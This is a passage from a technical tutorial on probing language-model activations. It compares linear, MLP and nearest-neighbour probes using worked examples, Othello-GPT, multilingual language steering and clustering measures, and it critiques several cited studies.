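At $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, the gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[yx]$ for the weights and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[y]$ for the bias. Both are zero because each author's clusters average to the origin and the authors are equally common. The loss is convex, so this point is its minimum, and the fitted probe gives every text a probability of one half. A probe with $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -1$ classifies three of the four clusters correctly, but it gives the wrong author a high probability on the fourth, so its average loss is 1.00 instead of 0.69.

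The size of the gap depends on how common each cluster is. If 40% of the texts are at (1, 1), 10% at (−1, −1) and 25% at each of B's clusters, logistic regression misclassifies only the smallest cluster and scores 90%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, although the clusters have not moved.

The gap disappears altogether if the activation has a third coordinate, $x_3 = x_1x_2$, which is 1 for A and −1 for B. The transformer's next MLP could compute something equivalent with two neurons. Many MLPs use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and

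$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 + x_2|$$

is 2 for A and 0 for B. Once the MLP has added this number to the residual stream, a linear probe can score 100%. The gap would be 50 points at one layer and zero at the next, so a positive gap is a property of one layer's coordinates and doesn't mean that the whole model treats the source non-linearly.

Linear probes also do poorly when the boundary between sources is curved. If source A fills a disc of radius 1 and source B lies on a ring of radius 3 around it, the best straight line classifies about 70% of points correctly and logistic regression 50%. Adding the squared length $\|x\|^2$ as a coordinate lets a linear probe separate the two sources completely.

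### Three sources on a line

A yes-or-no linear probe can also do worse than a k-NN probe where a softmax probe would not. Suppose three equally common sources form tight clusters at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A softmax probe can separate all three, but a yes-or-no linear probe can't pick out the middle source, because the other two lie on opposite sides of it. The linear score at 1 is the average of the scores at 0 and 2, so it can't be positive while both of those are negative. The best such probe is 67% accurate, the same as always answering "no", while the k-NN probe is 100% accurate.

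A least-squares probe can fail even when it has all three labels. It codes each source's label as 1 for texts from that source and 0 for the rest, then fits a straight line to each label:

| Position | Score for the first source | Score for the middle source | Score for the last source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

All three scores tie at position 1, and any deviation assigns the text to one of the outer sources, so the middle source never wins. If the gap in accuracy between the two probes comes from a yes-or-no question or from least squares, it will disappear when the experimenter fits a softmax probe to all the sources. This is worth trying before drawing conclusions about the activations.

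### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a representation that looked non-linear because of the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer on move lists from 20 million random legal games of Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between the player's own. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this result, because the error rate was only 0.02% for another model whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves.

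Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, only slightly better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. An MLP probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, but on at least 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board internally, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

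The activations were split at random, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and validation sets. This leakage probably doesn't explain the MLP probe's success, though, because the same leakage was possible with the untrained network, where the probe gained very little.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and changed the labels. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. They tested on 1,000 held-out games. With the original colour labels, the best accuracy was 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for an MLP probe. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%.

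The black/white labels are related to the mine/yours labels by an exclusive-or with whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when $ms = 1$, so the combinations of $m$ and $s$ give the same four clusters as the bylines. The MLP probe could multiply $m$ by $s$ to get the colour, but the linear probe could not.

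A rough calculation fits this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about $0.53 + 0.47/2$, or 76.5%. The linear probes for colour scored 75.0% in one study and 79.6% in the other, so they probably recovered very little information about colour.

One control, Nanda and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network, looks less reliable. It scored 34% to 37%, while always choosing the most likely state of each square at each move scored 61.8%. A well-fitted probe shouldn't do so much worse than that. Li and colleagues' untrained control, at 71% to 73% accuracy, is a more demanding comparison, and the trained model still scores much higher.

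Other evidence also suggests that the model tracks the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so they alternate between odd and even positions. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's activations to represent a different board and counted how many predicted moves were wrong for that board. In tests of flipping a disc's colour, the model made 2.72 errors per test case without intervention, 0.10 after the linear probe's direction was added to the residual stream, and 0.12 with the earlier method, which adjusts activations step by step using the MLP probe. For removing a disc, the corresponding figures were 2.73, 0.02 and 0.11. Both methods work, so these tests don't prove that the linear description is the only correct one, but it is simpler and at least as effective.

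Later work supports the main finding. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) retrained the model and found that linear probes for own, enemy and empty squares became more accurate from layer to layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that matches features to the board without supervision.

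The original Othello studies did not fit a k-NN probe, and one might not have beaten the linear probe. The activations encode 64 squares and the number of moves played, all of which can affect the distance between two activations. An activation's nearest neighbours might have similar boards overall but differ on a particular square. Unlike an MLP probe, a k-NN probe with a fixed distance can't ignore the other squares.

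Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a network that calculates gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. The neuron looks non-linear to a researcher who probes for distance, but Newton's law uses the squared distance. In the byline example, a probe for "the byline is true" would find a linear representation where a probe for the author finds none. A positive gap for source identity is therefore a good reason to try other labels, especially ones that describe the source relative to something else in the text.

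### Comparisons in ordinary language models

The hidden structure of natural text is much harder to check than an Othello board. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared linear and MLP probes across 25 language models. One task was to identify a word's lemma, or dictionary form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked". The other was to identify its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They defined the gap as the MLP probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's.

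For inflection in English, the linear and MLP probes both scored between 90% and 100% at every layer, mostly within 2 points of each other. For lemmas, the linear probe scored 80% to 100% in the first layers and then declined, falling from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large. The MLP probe scored 10 to 30 points higher than the linear probe on lemmas in most models. Li and Subramani conclude that models represent word identity linearly in early layers and increasingly non-linearly in later ones.

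There are two reasons to be cautious about the lemma result. First, the linear probe uses penalised least squares on 0-or-1 labels, the kind of fit that failed to identify the middle source in the example above, while the MLP probe ends in a softmax. Because the English data has 7,848 lemmas, this difference could account for part of the MLP's lead. Comparing the MLP with a softmax linear probe would settle this. Second, the lemma probes were hardly better at predicting real lemmas than at predicting arbitrary labels assigned to each word (a control task), so their accuracy mostly comes from memorising words.

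The results in other languages are also difficult to interpret. Li and Subramani report that the linear probe beat the MLP probe on lemmas in all five other languages, by 20 to 50 points, but the MLP is ahead in most of the average accuracies they list for French. An MLP probe can do worse on lemmas because it has only 64 hidden units. It has to choose among as many as 24,140 lemmas in German using just 64 numbers, whereas the linear probe can use every dimension of the activation. This is much less of a problem for source identity. With two sources, two hidden units can reproduce any linear score $z$, since $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$.

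Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports larger gaps and also calls them probe gaps, but the linear readout is the model's own unembedding matrix rather than a trained probe. This matrix normally turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Applying it to an earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens, shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Billa counts an activation as correct if the right answer scores highest among about 256,000 tokens. For the non-linear readout, a trained MLP adjusts the activation before the same matrix produces the scores.

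On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the logit lens scored 28.0% at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B, while the MLP readout scored 100%. In the first 16 layers the logit lens scored zero on all five kinds of prompt, but a trained logistic regression probe reached over 93% classification accuracy at every layer. Information can therefore be linearly decodable many layers before it aligns with the model's output matrix.

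The paper also reports results for a "tuned lens", which adds a learned affine correction (a linear map plus a constant) before the unembedding. This raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%. Since a linear correction achieved this, much of the gap at that layer must come from poor alignment with the output rather than from non-linear encoding. Billa acknowledges that the logit lens measures alignment with one particular projection, but elsewhere treats a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding.

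The measure works well for its intended purpose of predicting where adding a vector to the activations will change the output. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering in early layers had no effect even though the trained linear probe did well there.

### Finding the cause of a positive gap

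The easiest follow-up is to fit a small MLP probe on the same folds, starting with two hidden units and increasing to perhaps 32. Two units are enough for the byline example, but training can get stuck with so few, so the experimenter should try several random starts and choose among them on the inner folds. If the MLP probe does about as well as the k-NN probe, the shape of the boundary probably explains the gap. If the k-NN probe still does much better, there may be leakage, or the sources may occupy more distinct patches than a small MLP can separate.

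A kernel probe gives more control over the shape. Its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training activations:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i).$$

With $K(x, x') = (1 + x \cdot x')^2$, the probe is equivalent to a linear probe with the square of every coordinate and the product of every pair as extra inputs. In 768 dimensions that adds 295,296 inputs, but the kernel avoids computing them individually. This probe can solve both the byline example and the disc inside a ring. Another common choice, $K(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma\|x - x'\|^2)$, can produce boundaries of almost any shape and behaves rather like a smooth version of k-NN. If the first kernel already matches k-NN's accuracy, squares and pairwise products are enough to explain k-NN's advantage over the linear probe. Both kernels can easily fit noise, so their penalties need tuning on the inner folds.

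To test whether the sources form several clusters, the experimenter can split each source before fitting the linear probe:

1. Group each source's training activations into $m$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places $m$ centres and assigns each point to the closest one.
2. Give every cluster its own label, so that $K$ sources produce $Km$ labels.
3. Fit a softmax probe to these labels.
4. On the test set, count a prediction as correct if the predicted cluster belongs to the right source.

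With $m = 2$, this raises the linear probe's accuracy on the bylines from 50% to 100%. The combined classifier is no longer linear, since each source's region is a union of smaller regions with flat sides. A simpler variant assigns each activation to the closest centre. With $m = 1$ it is the nearest-centroid rule, and with a centre for every training point it is 1-NN. Increasing $m$ therefore moves it from a linear probe towards a nearest-neighbour probe.

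If accuracy jumps at a small value of $m$ and then levels off, there are probably a few distinct clusters. A slow rise is more typical of a curved boundary. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the clusters are distinct, because k-means will also cut a continuous ring into arcs.

K-means may also miss the relevant clusters if the largest differences between activations come from something else. Splitting by a known variable is better if there is a plausible one. In Othello, that variable is whose turn it is. On Black's turns "mine" always means black, so a linear probe fitted only to those turns could predict colour under the original labels. For source identity, good candidates are the position in the sequence, the current token, the topic and the prompt. A separate linear probe for each value has less training data, so it is fairer to compare each one with a single linear probe trained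 on a random subset of the same size.

### How powerful a probe should be

Using an MLP to explain a gap between probes has a long-standing problem. If the MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, the activations may already represent source identity, or the MLP may have learned to compute it from other features.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the best-performing probe available. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$, which is how much $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

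$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains, without knowing the true probabilities. But a probe's average log loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ can never be lower than this quantity, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

The smaller the probe's loss, the closer the bound is to the true value. For two equally common sources, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. In the byline example, logistic regression has a loss of 1 bit, so it shows only that the activations contain at least zero bits about the author. A good MLP probe has a loss close to zero, which shows that the activations contain nearly the full bit. On this view, a weaker probe just gives a worse estimate.

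Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised the opposing concern, asking whether a probe with high accuracy has found linguistic structure in a representation or just learned the task. The same question applies to Billa's geography results, where Gemma-2-2B answered only 60.1% of the prompts correctly but the MLP readout scored 100%. The MLP had about 2.4 million parameters and was trained on 80% of only 564 prompts. We can't tell from the accuracy whether the model had the right answers internally but failed to produce them, or whether the MLP learned some geography itself.

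Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy because mutual information does not distinguish learning the task from extracting the structure. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the distinction is also valid in information theory. They also find that the two groups' methods for choosing a probe have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and that their choices agree closely in practice.

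*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the probe instead of choosing a single probe. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends. How complex a probe should be was still an open question in 2025, when *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* described the arguments for simple and complex probes and settled on an MLP with 50 hidden units as a compromise. For source identity, it takes little extra work to follow the advice of *Pareto Probing* and plot accuracy against the number of hidden units, starting with the linear probe.

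Linear probes also have a practical argument in their favour. After a normalisation step, the attention heads and MLP neurons in the next layer begin by taking linear functions of the residual stream. They can therefore use linearly decodable information immediately, whereas the model has to compute an exclusive-or first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this ease of extraction might be why linear representations emerge, but leave a full explanation to future work.

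### What "non-linearly present" means

Pimentel and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty with their own approach. If a language model gives every context a different representation, those representations contain exactly as much information about any label as the text does. They conclude that probing needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

If every different sequence of tokens produces a different activation, a sufficiently powerful classifier could recover the tokens from the activation, use Bayes' rule to infer the source, and reach the accuracy ceiling. It could do this at any layer, even in an untrained network. It could also work out whether the text so far contains an even number of commas. The claim that the source is "non-linearly present" is therefore almost uninformative unless it includes limits on the probe, such as "an MLP with eight hidden units,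 trained on 2,000 sequences, reached 90%".

The k-NN probe can't compute new features, so its success on new sequences shows that activations from the same source tend to be close together under the chosen distance, not only that they contain information about the source. If a network gave every sequence of tokens its own random vector, the vectors would preserve all the information, but the neighbours of a new sequence would have nothing to do with its source, and the k-NN probe would score at chance.

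That closeness need not come from training, because two texts by the same author may share a lot of vocabulary, and even an untrained network can give them similar activations.

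## When the linear probe does better, and when the two agree

The gap is negative when variation unrelated to the source dominates the distances between activations, because a linear probe can give that variation zero weight and a k-NN probe with a fixed distance can't. This can happen if the source affects activations along one or two directions, while the topic, the position or the generator's hidden state moves them along many others.

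As an illustration, suppose the source sets one coordinate $s$ to exactly −1 or +1, while 200 other coordinates $z_i$ are independent noise with a variance of 1. A linear probe that uses only $s$ is always right. The squared distance between two activations is

$$\|x-x'\|^2 = (s-s')^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{200}(z_i-z_i')^2.$$

The sum averages 400, with a standard deviation of 40. A difference in source adds $2^2 = 4$, a tenth of a standard deviation. With 5,000 training sequences, the nearest neighbour has the right source only about 62% of the time. This and the other accuracies for this example are approximate. Whitening would change nothing, because every coordinate already has a variance of 1.

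A larger $k$ helps here, as it did with the Gaussian clouds, and a vote among 501 neighbours is right about 99% of the time. With 2,000 noisy coordinates instead of 200, the same vote is right only about 78% of the time, although the boundary still classifies every activation correctly.

Topics can lower the k-NN probe's accuracy in a different way, by limiting how many training sequences it can use. Suppose the 5,000 sequences, with 200 noisy coordinates again, fall into 50 equally common topics that lie far apart. The nearest 100 training sequences then all share the test sequence's topic, and raising k further only adds sequences from other topics, where both sources are equally common. The k-NN probe in effect has 100 training sequences instead of 5,000, and its accuracy drops to about two thirds. The linear probe still learns from all 5,000, because the source direction is the same in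 every topic. But if sequences on the same topic were nearly identical apart from the source, the k-NN probe would do well however far apart the topics were.

### Language as the source

The clearest measured case of a negative gap comes from multilingual models. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) fitted both probes to predict a sentence's language. Language is the source here, but it is visible in the tokens' vocabulary and script, so the model hardly needs to infer it and the accuracy ceiling should be high.

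One of their models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is an ordinary language model with 500 million parameters. The other, LaBSE, is a sentence encoder of similar size, whose training pushes translations of the same sentence towards similar vectors in the last layer. Lopo and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence. They report F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum. These are the results on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into 204 languages, next to the average cosine similarity between translations across all their datasets:

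| Model | Layer | Similarity of translations | Linear F1 | k-NN F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | First | 0.59 | 94.21 | 83.69 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Middle | 0.92 | 91.76 | 55.32 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Last | 0.37 | 92.46 | 71.73 |
| LaBSE | First | 0.63 | 95.13 | 88.35 |
| LaBSE | Middle | 0.76 | 94.18 | 78.85 |
| LaBSE | Last | 0.75 | 70.89 | 3.92 |

The gap is about −36 points in Qwen's middle layer and −67 in LaBSE's last. Lopo and colleagues attribute this to translations converging in these layers, so that activations lie close to others with a similar meaning instead of others in the same language. In support of this, languages whose sentences were most similar to their translations tended to be the hardest for the k-NN probe, with a correlation of −0.43 in Qwen's middle layer and −0.71 in LaBSE's last.

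But the similarity of translations can't be the whole explanation, because it is almost the same in LaBSE's middle and last layers, where the k-NN scores are 79 and 4. A high cosine similarity may also come from a large component that all activations share, regardless of the sentence's meaning. The k-NN probe's score depends on whether a sentence is closer to its translations than to unrelated sentences in its own language, so explaining it also requires the similarity between unrelated sentences.

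### How much of the gap comes from the method

The k-NN probe compared each test sentence with 200 reference sentences per language, 40,800 in all, and took a vote among the nearest 256. At most 200 of those votes can come from the correct language, so at least 56 always go to others. These votes don't lower the score if each language forms a tight cluster, but they can lower it severely if the distances between sentences depend mainly on meaning.

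Lopo and colleagues don't say whether the 200 sentences are the same in every language. Suppose they are, and suppose each activation is the sum of a meaning vector and a much smaller language vector at right angles to it. The nearest reference sentence is then the one closest in meaning, in the right language, so a 1-NN probe would always be correct. A linear probe would be too. But a 256-NN probe would take votes from all 204 translations of that sentence and 52 translations of the next closest in meaning. The right language would tie with 51 others at two votes each, and breaking the tie at random would give the right answer 1.9% of the time.

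This case is invented, but LaBSE's last layer has k-NN scores close to that figure, 3.92 on FLORES-200 and 1.63 on another translated collection, NTREX-128. On NusaX, a set of 12 languages used mostly in Indonesia, the score is 0.00, although random guessing would be right 8% of the time. Ties might explain this as well. A program that always breaks ties in the same order, for example alphabetically, would output only the same few languages. Repeating the test with $k=1$ would show how much of the gap comes from the number of neighbours voting.

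The two probes also had different training data. Lopo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each dataset, while the k-NN probe always used reference sentences from FLORES-200. On the other two datasets, only the k-NN probe was tested on a different kind of text from its reference sentences, so FLORES-200 gives the fairest comparison.

Averaging over tokens also affects the gap between the two probes. LaBSE has a special token whose activation can represent the whole sentence. With that activation instead of the average, the last layer on FLORES-200 scores 30.03 with the linear probe and 7.65 with k-NN, so the gap shrinks from −67 points to −22.

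The differences between layers are more reliable than the size of any one gap. The reference sentences and $k$ were the same at every layer, so Qwen's k-NN score must have fallen from 84 to 55 and recovered to 72 because of changes in the activations. The linear score barely changed. In the middle of the network, language accounts for a smaller share of the distance between sentences, but a linear probe can decode it almost as well as at other layers.

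### Steering with language vectors

Lopo and colleagues also used the middle layer of Qwen to change the language of the output. They first applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which languages differ most compared with the variation within each language. They kept 100 of these directions, from an activation with 896 dimensions, and a linear classifier restricted to them was about 91% accurate. The vector $v_l$ for language $l$ is its average activation along these directions, leaving out any that the classifier hardly uses for that language. To switch from language $a$ to language $b$, they changed each activation $h$ to

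$$h' = h + \alpha\,(v_b - v_a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

They tested this on the instruction-tuned version of the model with English questions and nine target languages. When they shifted the activations for both the prompt and the answer, an automatic language detector detected the target language in at least 99.5% of answers for every target. When they shifted only the prompt's activations, the rate ranged from 64.5% for Chinese to 99% for Thai.

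The answers were not always good. Native speakers rated 30 answers per condition from 1 to 5. The steered Thai answers averaged 1.10 for naturalness, compared with 1.70 for answers to questions asked in Thai. The steered Indonesian answers scored higher than their baseline, at 2.77 compared with 1.83.

Lopo and colleagues also ran a benchmark in which the model is asked in English to answer in another language. Steering raised the base model's pass rate from 29% to 79%, while five worked examples in the prompt raised it only to 57%. They chose $\alpha$ by its score on this benchmark, which probably inflates the steering result a little.

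Steering therefore worked in the layer where the k-NN score was lowest, so a large negative gap doesn't mean that the label has no effect on later layers. But the steering vectors come from averages for each language rather than from the linear probe's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe's directions have the same effect.

### System prompts and unchanged geometry

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) seems to show a similar split between what a linear probe can decode and how activations are arranged. Usama and Chang wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a user's message) in five categories: minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area. They ran 100 queries with each prompt, and with no system prompt, on 17 models.

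For each layer, a linear probe was trained to predict the category from the activation with a system prompt minus the activation without one. In the 14 smaller models, the probe was over 85% accurate at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance.

They measured the overall geometry by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of a query's tokens without and with the system prompt, and a bar means that the average over tokens has been subtracted, then

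$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|\bar Y^\top \bar X\|_F^2}{\|\bar X^\top \bar X\|_F\,\|\bar Y^\top \bar Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and uniform scaling. Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its CKA falls below 0.95. Persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers on average, but safety prompts changed only 7.3%, about the same as minimal prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that models reliably encode safety prompts but do not act on them deeply.

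CKA can't support that conclusion by itself. Suppose a system prompt adds the same vector $v$ to every token's activation. Subtracting the average removes $v$, so $\bar Y = \bar X$ and CKA is exactly 1. But the probe works on the difference between the activations, which is $v$, so it could identify the prompt perfectly. Such a shift can still have a large effect on behaviour. When Lopo and colleagues added the same vector at every position, the model answered in another language, though CKA would still be 1 in the layer where they added it.

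Usama and Chang also took the layers with the lowest CKA and replaced their activations with those from a run without a system prompt. In 16 of 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same in the layers with the highest CKA. But they used ten coding queries and measured how many lines of the output looked like code, so the test has little bearing on safety prompts.

The linear probe's accuracy also needs a caveat, because the 1,900 differences came from only 19 prompts and Usama and Chang do not mention keeping each prompt's differences in the same fold. If they split the differences at random, the probe could have learned to recognise each prompt and memorised its category, which is easy with 19 prompts and thousands of dimensions. Holding out whole prompts would test whether the activations encode the category.

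The contrast between the linear probe and CKA is not a negative probe gap either. Subtracting the activation for the same query removes much of the variation that would otherwise dominate the distances, so a k-NN probe on the differences might do as well as the linear probe.

### When the gap is close to zero

Two probes with the same accuracy can reach it in very different circumstances.

| Situation | Accuracy of both probes | Distances | Clustering without labels |
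|---|---|---|---|
| Tight clusters | Near 100% | Pairs from the same source are almost always closer than pairs from different sources | Recovers the sources |
| Broad clouds with a clear boundary | Near 100% | The two kinds of pair overlap | Often finds other groups, or none |
| Weak evidence in the tokens | At a ceiling well below 100% | The two kinds of pair overlap | At best separates sequences by their more probable source |
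| Source present but missed | Well below the ceiling | The two kinds of pair overlap | Mostly finds other groups |

The accuracy ceiling distinguishes the last two rows. Both probes can miss a source that the activations encode if its boundary is non-linear and other variation dominates the distances. In the byline example, whether two coordinates had the same sign determined the author exactly. If those two coordinates are among 200 noisy ones, a linear probe scores 50% and a 1-NN probe trained on 5,000 sequences scores about 53%.

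### Comparing distances

To separate tight clusters from broad clouds, the experimenter can start with average distances. Let $V$ be the total variance of the activations within each source, summed over all coordinates, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two source means. The average squared distance is then

$$D_{\text{within}} = 2V, \qquad D_{\text{between}} = 2V + \Delta^2.$$

In the example with 200 noisy coordinates, these are 400 and 404, a ratio of 1.01. If we draw one pair from the same source and another from different sources, the same-source pair is closer together about 53% of the time. For tight, well-separated clusters, the figure would be close to 100%.

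A high ratio doesn't prove that there are clusters. In the evenly filled square, with source A on the left and source B on the right, the ratio is 2.2, because points in the same half are closer together on average.

A better check compares each activation's distance to the nearest activation from its own source with its distance to the nearest activation from another source. In the square, these distances are about equal for points next to the dividing line. With tight clusters, the nearest activation from another source is always much further away than the nearest from the same source. The check should use one activation per sequence, so that the nearest activation can't come from the same text.

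### Clustering without the labels

A stricter test is to group the activations without using the labels and then compare the groups with the sources. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Let $R$ be the share of all pairs of activations on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both members together or by keeping them apart. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]},$$

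where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the agreement expected by chance. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated groupings.

The ARI depends on the clustering algorithm. K-means with two centres will cut the evenly filled square in half even though it has no gap, and if the cut runs from top to bottom, the ARI will be close to 1. Density-based clustering finds dense regions separated by sparser ones, so it shouldn't divide the square.

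*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* compares linear probes with density-based clustering on 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. In ResNet152, a convolutional image classifier, the linear probe's accuracy rose almost steadily through the network. The ARI between the clusters and the 300 classes stayed at zero until layer 142 of 153, then climbed to 0.55. So for most of the network, the linear probe got better at telling the classes apart even though the activations formed no clusters that matched them.

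A low ARI can also mean that the clusters are finer than the labels. At layer 142, 97% of the images were in two large clusters, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. In later layers, these clusters split into individual classes, and the ARI for animals against artefacts fell from 0.22 to 0, although a linear probe for the same distinction stayed at its maximum accuracy. The same could happen if each source formed a separate cluster for every topic. Cluster purity, the share of each cluster that belongs to its most common source, is therefore worth reporting too. In the last layer of ResNet152, the most common class made up 90% of the average cluster.

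High agreement among neighbours doesn't guarantee clusters either. The same work examined iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images without labels. Around layer 20, 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, about a hundred times the chance rate, but the ARI for the classes was essentially zero at every layer. A k-NN probe can evidently do far better than chance on a generative model that has no categorical encoding.

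In ResNet152, neighbours came to agree before clusters formed. Agreement among neighbours in the last layer grew mostly in the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, while the ARI kept rising until the end. These are all image models, so the order may differ in language models.

### Clusters by task in a language model

In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2024) found strong clusters in a small transformer trained on artificial instructions. Each sequence contained an instruction that determined the task, a one-token input and a one-token output. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model had to identify the task to predict the output. As with source identity, the model received no label for the task.

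Wu and Varshney grouped the activations at the input token with k-means. The clusters' agreement with the tasks rose during training and was stronger in later layers. By the end, its F1 score was above 0.9, even on a set that included pairs of instructions from different tasks that differed by only one word, so the clusters can't simply reflect similar wording. For instructions the model had not seen, the share of nearest training examples with the same task also rose sharply.

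They did not compare linear and k-NN probes for the task, but another of their experiments suggests that a linear probe would do well. They trained a small classifier on the last layer to detect a chosen set of tasks, so that they could change the model's answers on those tasks alone. Accuracy on the other tasks fell by 8.7 points with a linear classifier and by 8.0 with a three-layer MLP.

The result is a useful precedent, but the method is biased towards finding clusters. Wu and Varshney applied t-SNE before k-means whenever it improved the clustering score, and t-SNE can make groups look more separate than they are. They also tested five open language models on natural instructions in three broad categories (knowledge, linguistic tasks and translation). The ARI ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, but only for each model's best layer. The categories may also differ enough in vocabulary for that alone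 to produce the clusters.

### Clusters that come from strong evidence

Even clear clusters that match the sources don't show that the model encodes the source as a category. If the activation stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails for the two coins with heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then after 25 tosses this number averages 5 for coin A and −5 for coin B, with a standard deviation of 4.9 for each, so the two sources overlap in one broad hump. After 100 tosses the averages are 20 and −20 and the standard deviation is 9.8, so the sources form two distinct groups. The activation stores the same running count throughout, and the groups appear only because most long sequences contain strong evidence for one coin.

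Ambiguous sequences can separate the two explanations. With synthetic sources, the experimenter can pick out sequences whose source posterior is between 0.3 and 0.7 and measure where their activations lie on the line between the two source centroids:

$$t = \frac{(x - c_A)\cdot(c_B - c_A)}{\|c_B - c_A\|^2}.$$

The value $t$ is 0 at the centroid of source A and 1 at the centroid of source B. If the model stores a running count or the posterior itself, ambiguous sequences will have $t$ near 0.5. If it encodes the source as a category, most of them will have $t$ near 0 or 1. After 100 tosses, only about 3% of sequences are this ambiguous, so the test needs several thousand sequences to include enough of them.

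## Checking that the model learned the source and uses it

Even when a probe reaches the accuracy ceiling on cleanly split data, it may have found something that only correlates with the source, the information may have been readable before any training, or the model may never use it. It makes sense to check first whether the label is confounded, because if it is, the other two checks will test the wrong thing.

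### Is the label really the source?

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 questions to the language model Qwen3-14B. The questions came from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (picking the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 predicted the kind of reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy. But each kind came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark. For example, it could have used the number of answer options to identify the abductive questions, which had two while the others had four. Even without the abductive questions, the probe separated the other two kinds almost perfectly, so it must have had other cues, such as topic and wording.

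Sahoo and colleagues tested what the probe was using by predicting each activation from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracting the prediction. A new probe trained on the remainder scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that task format explains the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong. A regression given the benchmark's name can predict each benchmark's average activation, and subtracting that prediction leaves all three classes with nearly the same average. A linear probe can then barely separate them, as in the byline example. Because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, the subtraction would also have removed any real signal about reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove genuine signal and suggest repeating the test without the benchmark's name. The study does show that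 accuracy can't separate reasoning from format in a design like this one. One of its other checks also looks wrong. A classifier given only the number of options should score 67%, since two options always mean abduction, but the paper reports 33.3%.

Whether a feature is a confound depends on the claim. If source A always ends its paragraphs with a blank line and source B never does, blank lines are good evidence of the source. They are a confound only if the claim is about something narrower than source identity, such as writing style.

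### Matching length, format and vocabulary

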